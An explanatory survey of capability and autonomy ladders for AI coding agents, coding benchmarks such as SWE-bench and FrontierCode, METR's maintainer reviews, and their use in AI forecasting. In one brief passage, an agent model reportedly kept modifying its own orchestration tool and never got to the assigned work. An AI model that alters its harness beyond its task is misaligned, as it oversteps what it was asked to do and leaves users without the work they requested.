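# Capability Levels for AI Coding Agents, from Single Features to Judgement Across Projects, and Their Use in Forecasting

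## What capability ladders are and what forecasters use them for

A capability ladder is an ordered list of levels for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, each defined by what a system at that level can do. Engineers, AI companies and forecasters use these ladders to describe how far AI has come and to estimate when it will reach higher levels. Many ladders cover programming because automated coding is central to many scenarios of rapid AI progress.

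Most systems on these ladders are coding agents. A coding agent is a language model (a program that produces text, including computer code) with tools that let it read files, edit code and run programs over many steps. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, keeps notes and starts each new step. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Many large programs do not fit, so the scaffold has to select which files and notes the model receives at each step.

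Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI emphasizes that the system completes tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own steps and tools. A model's level is also hard to separate from its scaffold, the software and tools around it. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend that evaluators test the whole system, tools included. They concede that the intelligence they attribute to a model then depends on its scaffold, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A level on a coding ladder therefore belongs to a model and its scaffold together, and the same model may be at different levels in two companies' products.

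### The four parts of a ladder

A capability ladder needs four parts to support forecasting: something to rank, a definition of each level, a test of whether a system has reached that level, and a rule for converting progress into a date. All four appear in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, a Second Thoughts essay by Steve Newman, one of the three engineers who built what became Google Docs.

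Newman ranks software projects by the human labour they take, contrasting a project of one person-year with one of 100 person-years. He holds that AI will not have automated software engineering until it can lead projects of the larger size. To estimate when that will happen, he uses measurements of the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. The time horizon was about two hours when he wrote, and he assumes it doubles every seven months. At 2,000 working hours a year, 100 person-years is 200,000 hours, which is 100,000 times the starting length, or between 16 and 17 doublings. Newman counted 16 and arrived at about the beginning of 2035, then added a few more years to get from a 50% success rate to full competence. The same measurements gave preliminary evidence of a four-month doubling time, which brought the date forward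 to the early 2030s.

The parts of this ladder are only loosely connected. The measurements covered tasks that a computer could grade automatically, and the longest were far shorter than 100 person-years, so the date depends on a trend continuing far beyond the work that anyone had tested. Newman acknowledged this, describing his estimates as "balanced on the slender reed of a single graph". His ladder is still more complete than most, because many only define levels.

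### One firm, three levels

Several accounts of coding agents follow roughly the same order, from a single feature to a whole project to the judgement an engineer forms over many projects. An invented firm that sells appointment software to dental clinics can illustrate this order.

The clinics ask for a way to export their appointment lists as CSV files, which any spreadsheet program can open. An agent finds the code that produces the lists, writes the export, adds a button and runs the firm's existing tests. At the single-feature level, an agent makes one bounded change like this to an existing program, and the change must both work and fit the program. For instance, if receptionists cannot see medical notes on the screen, the files they export must not contain them. An engineer at the firm can check the result in an afternoon.

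At the whole-project level, an agent plans, builds and maintains a program made of many dependent parts. Suppose the firm next wants a billing system that handles invoices, card payments, tax, refunds and reminders for late payers. How the agent chooses to record payments in the first week limits what the refund code can do six months later, and when the tax rules change, the agent has to find all the code that relied on the old ones. Checking is slower at this level because some mistakes are discovered only when an accountant closes the books for the year.

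Then the firm buys a competitor and plans a new billing system for the combined business. To keep the design simple, the engineers propose to store only each clinic's current balance and overwrite it after every payment. The agent, which has worked on other billing systems, warns that the design will fail because nobody will be able to reconstruct how a balance came about once clinics start to dispute charges. It gives this warning without being asked to review the idea, and before there is any code to test. The agent is using cross-project judgement, or domain intuition, which is a sense of what will work, what will break and what is worth doing, formed over several projects in a field.

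The last case is also the hardest to recognise from outside, because advice against overwriting balances is widely published and a model could repeat it from its training text without having carried anything over from earlier work. A good test would need a situation where the published advice is missing or wrong.

The order is informal, with no standards body to maintain it and no known originator. Newman comes closest to setting it out. He recalls that three people built the first version of Google Docs in about four months, fixing problems as they arose and keeping the whole system in their heads. His later company, Scalyr, took dozens of engineers ten years. There he needed to review a month of operational trouble and find the one change that would remove a whole category of faults, and he drew on lessons from large projects at Google between the two. He writes that his earlier self could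 not have done it. His account only partly matches the three levels, because he ranks projects by size and credits much of his judgement to years spent inside a single large project, whereas the informal order emphasises having seen several.

### Driving levels, levels of AGI and OpenAI's five levels

The usual model for AI capability ladders is the scale for driving automation. In January 2014 SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, issued a classification with six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels describe how a person and a system divide the work of driving. At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must take over on request. A Level 4 system handles its own failures, but only under set conditions, such as a particular district or type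 of road. At Level 5 those conditions no longer apply.

The revised edition of SAE International's *J3016* (2021) calls the levels nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that they name different arrangements and imply nothing about merit, sophistication or order of deployment. For example, driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, although they demand far less of the technology than a Level 3 feature that handles open roads in bad weather. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International considers it impossible to specify a set of tests that would verify the level conclusively. Readers easily mistake the numbers for a ranking of technical progress, partly because SAE International's two-page summary of the 2014 edition, *Automated Driving*, refers to "a step-wise progression through the levels", though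 it also disclaims any particular order of market introduction.

Sourcegraph, the company behind the coding assistant Cody, adapted SAE International's scheme to programming and added a claim about order that SAE had refused to make. Sourcegraph's *How we're thinking about the levels of code AI* says a system must achieve each level before the next, because an assistant that cannot complete a few lines well will not manage larger changes. Adding a feature is at level 3, and level 4 begins when people no longer review the finished code. The step to level 4 concerns the autonomy level, or how much work a person hands over. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats this as a design decision separable from capability.

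In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They compared nine existing definitions and argued for describing a path instead of a single endpoint, with the driving levels as precedent. They rank systems by performance (depth) and generality (breadth), which is the range of tasks on which a system performs at a given level. The performance levels are mostly defined by percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill: Emerging (about equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), Competent (at least the 50th percentile), Expert (at least the 90th), Exceptional (at least the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). In September 2023 they judged the leading chatbots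 Competent at simple coding but only Emerging overall. They put autonomy in a separate table because greater capability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't require it.

Morris and colleagues defined the levels but left the benchmark for later work. They also did not specify which tasks count towards generality or what share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with making generality explicit, but finds the link between human percentiles and levels underspecified and notes that the scheme has no fixed procedure for revisions. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that included Morris, wrote that there was still no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI. They propose profiling each system across ten cognitive faculties and comparing it with a broad sample of adults who finished secondary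 school, not with skilled practitioners. The choice of comparison group matters for programming, because a system could outperform most adults, few of whom write code, and still fall short of the median professional.

Bloomberg made OpenAI's ladder public in July 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), the five levels are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations, and OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2. PYMNTS adds that reasoners solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and that agents can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. The criterion changes at each level, from conversation to problem-solving, length of independent work, originality and finally scale. These definitions allow for a system that can aid an invention before it can work alone for several days. Axios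 suspected that OpenAI had only shifted the vagueness to new terms, since "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to specify as AGI. The essay *Misnaming and Other Issues with OpenAI's Human Level* objects that the upper levels describe superintelligence but are labelled human-level AI.

Other scales attach numbers to every level. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a system at the "Agentic LLM" level must, among other conditions, handle at least three tools with at least 60% success when circumstances shift mildly. "Self-Improving AI" requires a positive rate of improvement for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. Two evaluators with the same data should reach the same verdict, which OpenAI's wording does not ensure. But precision alone does not show that 60% marks a real change in ability where 50% would not. The scheme also lets each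 domain tighten its thresholds over time, so the same label could mean different things in different years.

### Why forecasters want intermediate levels

Forecasters turned to levels because the endpoint of AI progress is hard to date and check. The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* notes that "human-level AI" has no canonical definition. It also considers a stricter endpoint, when unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but argues that this comes after the developments that deserve attention. When an endpoint is vague, people also disagree about whether it has already been reached. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, claimed that the model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition of it. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed in January 2026 and concluded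 that the field should set out clearer milestones whatever one thinks of the label.

Readers have no way to judge a forecast before its end date unless it also predicts what will happen along the way. Ryan Greenblatt raised this problem with Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He put the chance at around 6% and gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but wished that it had been more precise and had included predictions for the time before then. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* argues more generally that when estimates of the time to human-level AI range from a few years to several decades, observers can use specific capabilities along the way to monitor progress and calibrate their forecasts. In coding, the many possible milestones range from finishing one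 feature to the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Suppose a forecaster expects coding agents to reach the single-feature level in one year, the whole-project level in three and cross-project judgement in six, but they reach the first level a year late. Whether the other dates should move depends on how the levels are related. If each level is a prerequisite for the next, a long enough delay in reaching the first will delay the later ones. If the same causes drive progress at every level, the delay is also evidence of a slower pace, and the later dates should move by more than a year. But if judgement depends on something that single features never require, such as memory that lasts from one project to the next, the delay is weak evidence of how long the last step will take. If the levels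 have no fixed order, like SAE International's, agents may reach a higher one first.

Even a reliable order of levels would not show how far apart they are. An ordinal scale gives only the order, while equal steps on an interval scale also represent equal amounts. A forecaster who spaces three levels evenly along a calendar has assumed something like an interval scale without evidence.

Informed people disagree about whether knowing when agents reached a ladder's lower levels helps predict when they will reach the higher ones. Newman quotes an unpublished forecast that an agent able to plan, notice its mistakes and correct them will quickly progress to ever longer work by reusing those skills. He thinks this underrates large projects, which call for skills that small ones neither need nor teach. Morris and colleagues allow that progress might instead speed up once a system learns to acquire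 new skills. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the engineer Edward Yang (writing as ezyang, 2026) expects the trend to break when a job requires more background knowledge than a scaffold can supply as needed. He argues that some of that knowledge, such as experience of releasing a feature to users, comes only from doing the work, however long that takes.

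## Ladders of autonomy: how much of the work a person hands over

Programmers who discuss their experiences with coding agents mostly use ladders of autonomy, which rank how much of the work a person hands over. People choose that amount, so a rise may come from a more capable agent, a more trusting user or a different software setting. Forecasters who use these ladders have to distinguish between these causes.

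### Four ladders for programmers

Sourcegraph groups its levels by who starts the work and who reviews it. At levels 1 and 2, a developer asks for each piece of code and reads the result. At level 3, the developer sets an objective, the AI takes several steps towards it, and the developer reviews only the finished change. At level 4, the developer no longer reviews the work, and at level 5 the AI sets its own goals. Sourcegraph expects harder tasks at level 4 than at level 3 but concedes it has no useful way to specify the limits on task complexity, so the levels define the person's job much more precisely than the AI's ability.

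In *The Five Levels*, published in January 2026, the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro writes that he watched dozens of companies move through the same five tiers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, points out that there are six, because Shapiro counts from zero. The AI is "spicy autocomplete" at level 0, an intern at level 1 and a junior developer at level 2, and the person still reads every line. At level 3 the person reviews code full time, and at level 4 they manage agents by agreeing plans and specifications with them. At level 5, the "dark factory", nobody reads the code. Shapiro named this level after a robot-run plant that needs no lights.

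Steve Yegge, a software engineer and writer, set out eight levels when he launched Gas Town, a program that runs many copies of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code at once. The launch post is dated 1 January 2026 (Today in Tabs, *All Gas Town, No Brakes Town*, 2026). *The Missing Levels of AI-Assisted Development* (Nuri, 2026) lists the levels. At level 2, a developer uses an agent inside a code editor and approves its actions, and at level 3 the developer turns the approvals off. The model can be the same at both levels. According to O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*, Yegge puts the main transition at level 5, when the developer stops using the editor. At level 6 the developer runs several agents at once, at level 7 the developer coordinates ten or more by hand, and at level 8 software coordinates them.

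Nuri reads Yegge's first five levels as growing trust in one agent, whereas the top three depend on how many agents a person runs. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026) therefore splits the ladder into two scales, one for how far a single agent goes on its own and one for how many agents run and who coordinates them. On Yegge's single scale, a developer with ten mediocre agents outranks a developer with one excellent agent. Every's *The Eight Levels of AI Adoption* proposes a different eight levels, after its writer used Yegge's post in client presentations and found that it did not quite match personal experience.

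*Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how broad a request they receive. A level 2 system turns the description of a function into code. A level 3 system turns a technical goal, such as adding a cache, into a plan of changes across the program. A level 4 system receives a standing mandate in one domain, such as keeping a payment service reliable, and works out the goals itself. A level 5 system can do this in domains that are new to it. Of the four ladders, this one comes closest to ranking ability, because a system needs expertise to decide what a broad mandate requires. But the paper sets no pass mark, and a person can give a broad mandate to a weak agent.

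| Author | Date | Number of levels | What the ladder ranks | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcegraph | Undated, about 2023 | 6 (0 to 5) | Who starts the work and who reviews it | AI sets its own goals |
| Dan Shapiro | January 2026 | 6 (0 to 5) | The person's job, from typing to writing specifications | "Dark factory": nobody writes or reads code |
| Steve Yegge | January 2026 | 8 (1 to 8) | Trust in one agent, then the number of agents | The developer builds software to coordinate agents |
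| Hassan and colleagues | September 2025 | 6 (0 to 5) | Breadth of the request | Broad mandates in any technical domain |

The top levels of these ladders differ widely in difficulty. At StrongDM, a security software company, three engineers write specifications and choose test scenarios but neither write nor review code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) places them at Shapiro's level 5. According to Nuri, the team has worked this way since mid-2025 and has produced about 32,000 lines of code. Hassan and colleagues say their own level 5 does not yet exist.

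This emphasis on the person's role comes from the levels of driving automation. *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the lower levels as "you drive, you monitor" and the upper ones as "system drives, you ride". *A Critique of the NHTSA "Levels" for robocars* objected early on that such levels mislead and would probably not match the order in which the technology advanced.

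### The user's role as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (June 2025), by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It illustrates all five with one agent, keeping its model, tools, computer and task the same. The task is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

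An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant leaves the planning and research to the agent, which asks for preferences and direction along the way. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs something like a password or a decision on a consequential step. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

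Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability because the same agent can work at every level. They also note that a weak agent can run unsupervised if its task is simple enough. They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which each agent may operate.

The test they suggest for assigning a level also depends on the agent's capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help and, if it misses a pass mark, adds a little more human involvement each round until it succeeds. The agent's level is the least involvement with which it passes. A better model would usually need less help, so the test measures how much autonomy an agent can handle, though its developer may choose to allow less.

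### Separate scores for capability and permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) score each system separately on capability and permission. Capability runs from C1, a tool that returns results when called, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation. Permission runs from A1 to A5. An A2 system may only recommend, an A3 system acts under supervision, and an A4 system pursues a goal without approval for each step.

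Reviewers assess capability first, and the result caps the permission level, so a C4 system may have at most A4. They then consider how much harm a mistake could do, whether people could reverse it and who would be accountable for it, and they lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. A coding agent that saves changes to a version-controlled program poses little difficulty because engineers can restore the earlier version, but they cannot undo commands that an agent has already sent to a chemical plant.

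One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 because it breaks the goal into steps and assigns them to specialised agents, but they run it at A3, since an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. It could also run at A2 without a new capability assessment. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It has a C3 rating but only gives advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

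The capability score still depends partly on system design. The oil-field system fell short of C4 because its coordinating agent follows an established workflow instead of planning its own, and its builders could change that without changing the model. To track progress in models, a forecaster would have to hold the scaffold constant as well as the permissions.

### One model at three autonomy levels

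Suppose the dental-software firm from the earlier example has a C4 coding agent and asks it to fix faults in the appointment reminders. The model, scaffold, program and requests stay the same. The agent always works in a private copy of the program, where it can edit code and run tests, so it also gets the same feedback. The firm changes only what may happen to a finished fix.

Under an advice-only rule (A2), the agent suggests a fix, and an engineer reads it and makes the change. Under an approval rule (A3), the agent releases the fix itself once an engineer has agreed. Under an automatic-release rule (A4), the agent releases every fix that passes the tests, and engineers step in only if an alarm goes off.

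Suppose the agent gets 90 out of 100 fixes right. This rate is the same under all three rules, because nobody intervenes until the fix is finished. If the tests catch four of the ten bad fixes and a reviewing engineer catches another five, one bad fix reaches the clinics under the advice-only and approval rules, and six reach them under automatic release. Someone who saw only the move from A2 to A4 might report rapid progress in AI, although the agent hasn't improved and more faults reach the clinics.

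### Whether autonomy follows capability anyway

Defenders of autonomy ladders can reply that people hand over more work when results improve, so autonomy tracks capability in practice even if the two can differ in principle. Yegge's experience partly supports this. In an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2026), he said that Gas Town could not have launched before Claude Opus 4.5, and that users of earlier models had to break work into smaller pieces. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of the company's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

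But other data in the same study fit the reply less well. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The lack of jumps is weak evidence, since Anthropic plotted a seven-day average and users may take weeks to learn what a new model can do. The longest runs then shortened somewhat after mid-January. This is stronger evidence, because the causes Anthropic suggested, an influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work, don't involve a weaker model.

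More experienced users also give Claude Code more autonomy. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750. Some of that gap may exist because users who trust the tool are more likely to keep using it. Experienced users still supervised its work, and interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

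Knowledge of the task has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent typically took about five actions after a novice's instruction and about 12 after an expert's. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the model family, the month and the kind of work. Claude rated the users' expertise from the transcripts and may have made errors, but the result suggests that people give similar models quite different amounts of autonomy.

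A company can also raise autonomy for many users at once by changing a default. Claude Code used to ask for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans switched to an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Users had been approving 97% of the requests. Anthropic made the change after testing the automated check, so it depended partly on a technical advance in checking actions rather than in the agent's ability to write software.

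Newer models do not always support more autonomy either. Yegge later wrote that Gas Town worked brilliantly up to Opus 4.6 but failed with Opus 4.7, which kept adjusting Gas Town itself and never got to the real work (quoted in Willison, 2026). Capability evidently limits how much people can usefully hand over, but habits, expertise and default settings often keep them well below that limit.

### Checking tools and the level they allow

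Some developers think the tools that check an agent's work matter more than the model. Phoenix, in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, reports working at Shapiro's level 4 on his own projects, where strict automated checks and tests let him leave agents running overnight. On a client's old program with unreliable tests, he drops to level 2, using the same model in the same week. He compares this with Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate within a mapped area that the company has prepared.

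His comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks, because an old program full of undocumented knowledge is also harder for an agent to understand. Willison (2026) offers further support in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, which describes agents that write code and run it against specifications and scenarios until it passes, with no human review. Much of the agents' effort went into testing and simulating the systems the software connects to. Osmani makes the same point by comparing two tasks. A change to a payment system that has strong tests and is easy to reverse can justify more autonomy than automated documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source.

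Still, checks help an agent only if it can act on the results. A weak model may keep failing its tests, however good they are. Better checking therefore raises autonomy most on tasks that the model can already complete and that are easy to verify, meaning that a computer can check the results with little effort as the work goes on.

### What forecasters can infer from a rise in autonomy

If a team stops reviewing an agent's code and the software stays as reliable as before, a forecaster may infer that the agent, together with the team's remaining checks, is good enough for that kind of work. This gives a lower bound on the agent's ability but doesn't show when the agent reached that level, since the team might have been able to stop reviewing a year earlier. Even the lower bound can't be trusted if nobody has measured the results. Osmani warns that teams come to treat high autonomy as a mark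 of status and let agents run further than their checks justify.

Low autonomy is equally poor evidence of low ability, as ExxonMobil's advice-only system illustrates. Autonomy ladders also have a top level. A team like StrongDM's, where nobody reads the code, is already at the top of Shapiro's ladder and cannot rise further by giving its agents larger programs to build.

To use autonomy as evidence of progress, a forecaster would need to keep the tasks, scaffold, checks and pass mark fixed and record how much human help each new model needs. Feng and colleagues' test could be used this way. If the minimum help needed decreases under the same conditions, the models have improved. Forecasting AI's effects, such as the share of research it will carry out, requires estimating separately when people will permit agents to do the work, which may be long after agents can do it.

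## The first level: adding a single feature

A test of the single-feature level has to specify the program, the request and the standard for a finished change, all of which autonomy ladders leave open. Researchers have built many such tests, because open-source projects keep public records of thousands of small changes and the requests behind them. Agents now pass most of the tests that check only whether the new code works, but they do less well when a program's maintainers decide whether to accept the change.

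### What one bounded change requires

In *Agentic Software*, Cao (2026) lists four steps in any change to a program: understanding the change, finding where it belongs, making it without breaking anything else, and checking that it works. If other people will maintain the code, the change also has to follow the project's conventions. The export feature for the dental clinics illustrates all of these.

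The clinics did not say whether the exported file should include cancelled appointments, or whether a receptionist viewing one dentist's list wants to export only that dentist's patients. The agent has to ask, or work out the answers from how the program already prints lists.

Next, the agent has to find the right code. Suppose the program builds appointment lists in two places, once for the screen and once for a monthly report, and only the screen version hides medical notes from receptionists. If the agent copies the report code, the export will work, but it will show receptionists the medical notes.

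The edit is often short but easy to get slightly wrong. CSV files separate columns with commas, so a patient entered as "Lee, Anna" takes up two columns unless the export puts quotation marks around the name. If the program already has a function for this, the agent should use it instead of writing another.

The agent then runs the export and adds tests that will fail if a later change breaks it. A test that passes whether or not the feature exists is useless here. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore run an agent's new tests on the original program, without the feature, and require them to fail.

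Other features have to keep working too. The agent might change the program's shared date-formatting function to produce dates that a spreadsheet can read, and the next morning's reminders would then show patients dates in an unfamiliar format.

Conventions are the hardest part to check automatically. Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describe a task that required adding a function to print warnings and using it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a multi-line warning through the new function and printed the other lines directly to the error output. Users would see no difference, but if the maintainers later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go there.

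### How issue-fixing benchmarks work

The best-known tests of this level are based on SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023. Its tasks come from the repositories of 12 open-source Python projects, which hold each project's code and history. Users file issues to report faults or request features, and developers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The project's maintainers merge the changes they approve into the program. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), the builders of SWE-bench selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and included tests, then ran the tests to confirm that they failed before the change and passed after it.

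A model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and produces a set of edits called a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests the model has not seen. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, one set fails on the original code and should pass after the fix, while the other already passes and should still pass. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

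SWE-bench tests more than earlier benchmarks such as HumanEval, which required only a single function. A pass is good evidence that the agent understood the issue, found the relevant code and changed it without breaking anything the tests cover. But the grader ignores the agent's own tests, documentation and style.

Some passes are also wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in developers' tests, which may never run part of the changed code or may check its result too superficially. For the dental export, a test file with no commas in the names would have the first weakness, and a test that only counted rows would have the second. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier counts of such errors. In a manual analysis of 251 patches from an agent that used GPT-4, 12.75% were incorrect but passed. Among passing patches from three systems on a later version of the benchmark,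 an average of 7.8% were incorrect.

Correct patches can fail as well. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix fails if it uses any other name. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such tasks by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. It later audited 138 of the 500 that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in about 82 (59.4%). Those tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark, more than the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI estimated was flawed in the whole set.

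### Scores in late 2026

SWE-bench Verified scores are now mostly of historical interest. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Besides the flawed tests, OpenAI found that leading models from three companies could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. One task required a parameter that the issue did not name, and GPT-5.2 recalled the name from the project's release notes.

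OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but it soon had similar problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks. It could have done so because the tests checked too little or because it happened to guess an unstated requirement.

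DeepSWE, from the startup Datacurve, avoids some of these faults. Epoch AI describes its 113 tasks as written from scratch for 91 open-source repositories, with solutions that the projects never received, so models are less likely to have memorised them. People wrote the checks by hand to test what the program does rather than how the code does it. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 scored 70% when the benchmark came out. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, put GPT-5.6 Sol at 72% and the newer GPT-6 Astra at 68%. Results are similar on a benchmark for the programming language Kotlin, which JetBrains (2026) updated on 20 November. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, resolved 75.3% of its tasks, at an average of nine minutes and 84 cents each.

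Scores are lower on FrontierCode, a benchmark that Lu and colleagues introduced in June 2026. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and specified what they would require before merging a change. The grader runs tests, checks that the patch changes only what it needs to, and uses a language model to judge code quality. A patch that misses any requirement marked as a "blocker" scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the remaining criteria.

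Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, scores Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. The other six models in its comparison scored between 17.7% and 28.6%. These scores understate the share of acceptable patches, because a patch can clear every blocker and still lose marks for style. They also predate Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced two stronger coding models on 9 November.

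FrontierCode also has limitations. Its tasks are deliberately difficult, so a score of 45.5% does not mean that agents fail at about half of ordinary requests. Cognition also sells a coding agent. In June it said it had no plans to publish the tasks, to keep them out of training data. Outsiders therefore cannot audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro.

### From passing tests to mergeable code

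METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared automatic grading with human review of the same patches. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source repositories. Each issue had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's success rate was 38% by the tests those developers had written. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged none ready to merge.

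Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, so the detailed results are rough. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and two had other faults such as verbose or brittle code. One passed without implementing the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole task. An agent can therefore save most of the work on a feature and still score zero under a rule that counts only finished changes.

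The reviewers in that study did not maintain the projects. For a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. On the 95 tasks, 30 patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the automatic tests, compared with 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

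Maintainers do not always agree about what to merge, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68%. METR used this as the human baseline and divided each model's approval rate by it, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. These adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores from automatic tests, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests, even allowing for inconsistent reviewing.

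The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the original issue. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but more of its passing patches had faults in their core function. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 did substantially worse than Anthropic's models.

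It is less clear whether the gap was growing. The adjusted maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. But when METR counted only models that had led the field when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to support a forecast.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might have removed many of the style faults. Agents could also fix some problems by running a project's full set of automatic checks before submitting, since Hassan and colleagues report that many patches pass the benchmark's tests but fail these wider checks. But the study was lenient in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a fault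 in all four of the passing patches it reviewed in 2025.

The newest model in the maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is several generations old, and later evidence suggests that agents have improved at more than passing tests. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest FrontierCode tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because Cognition had revised the benchmark. In February 2026, METR also reported signs that recent models speed up experienced open-source developers, whereas those of early 2025 slowed them down. METR considers the size of the effect unreliable, partly because some developers kept work they expected AI to speed up out of the study.

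### Why the level has no sharp edge

A "single feature" can be almost any size. The human-written patches in METR's maintainer study changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in its 2025 study. Results on one set of changes may therefore be weak evidence about the other, even though both consist of bounded changes to existing programs.

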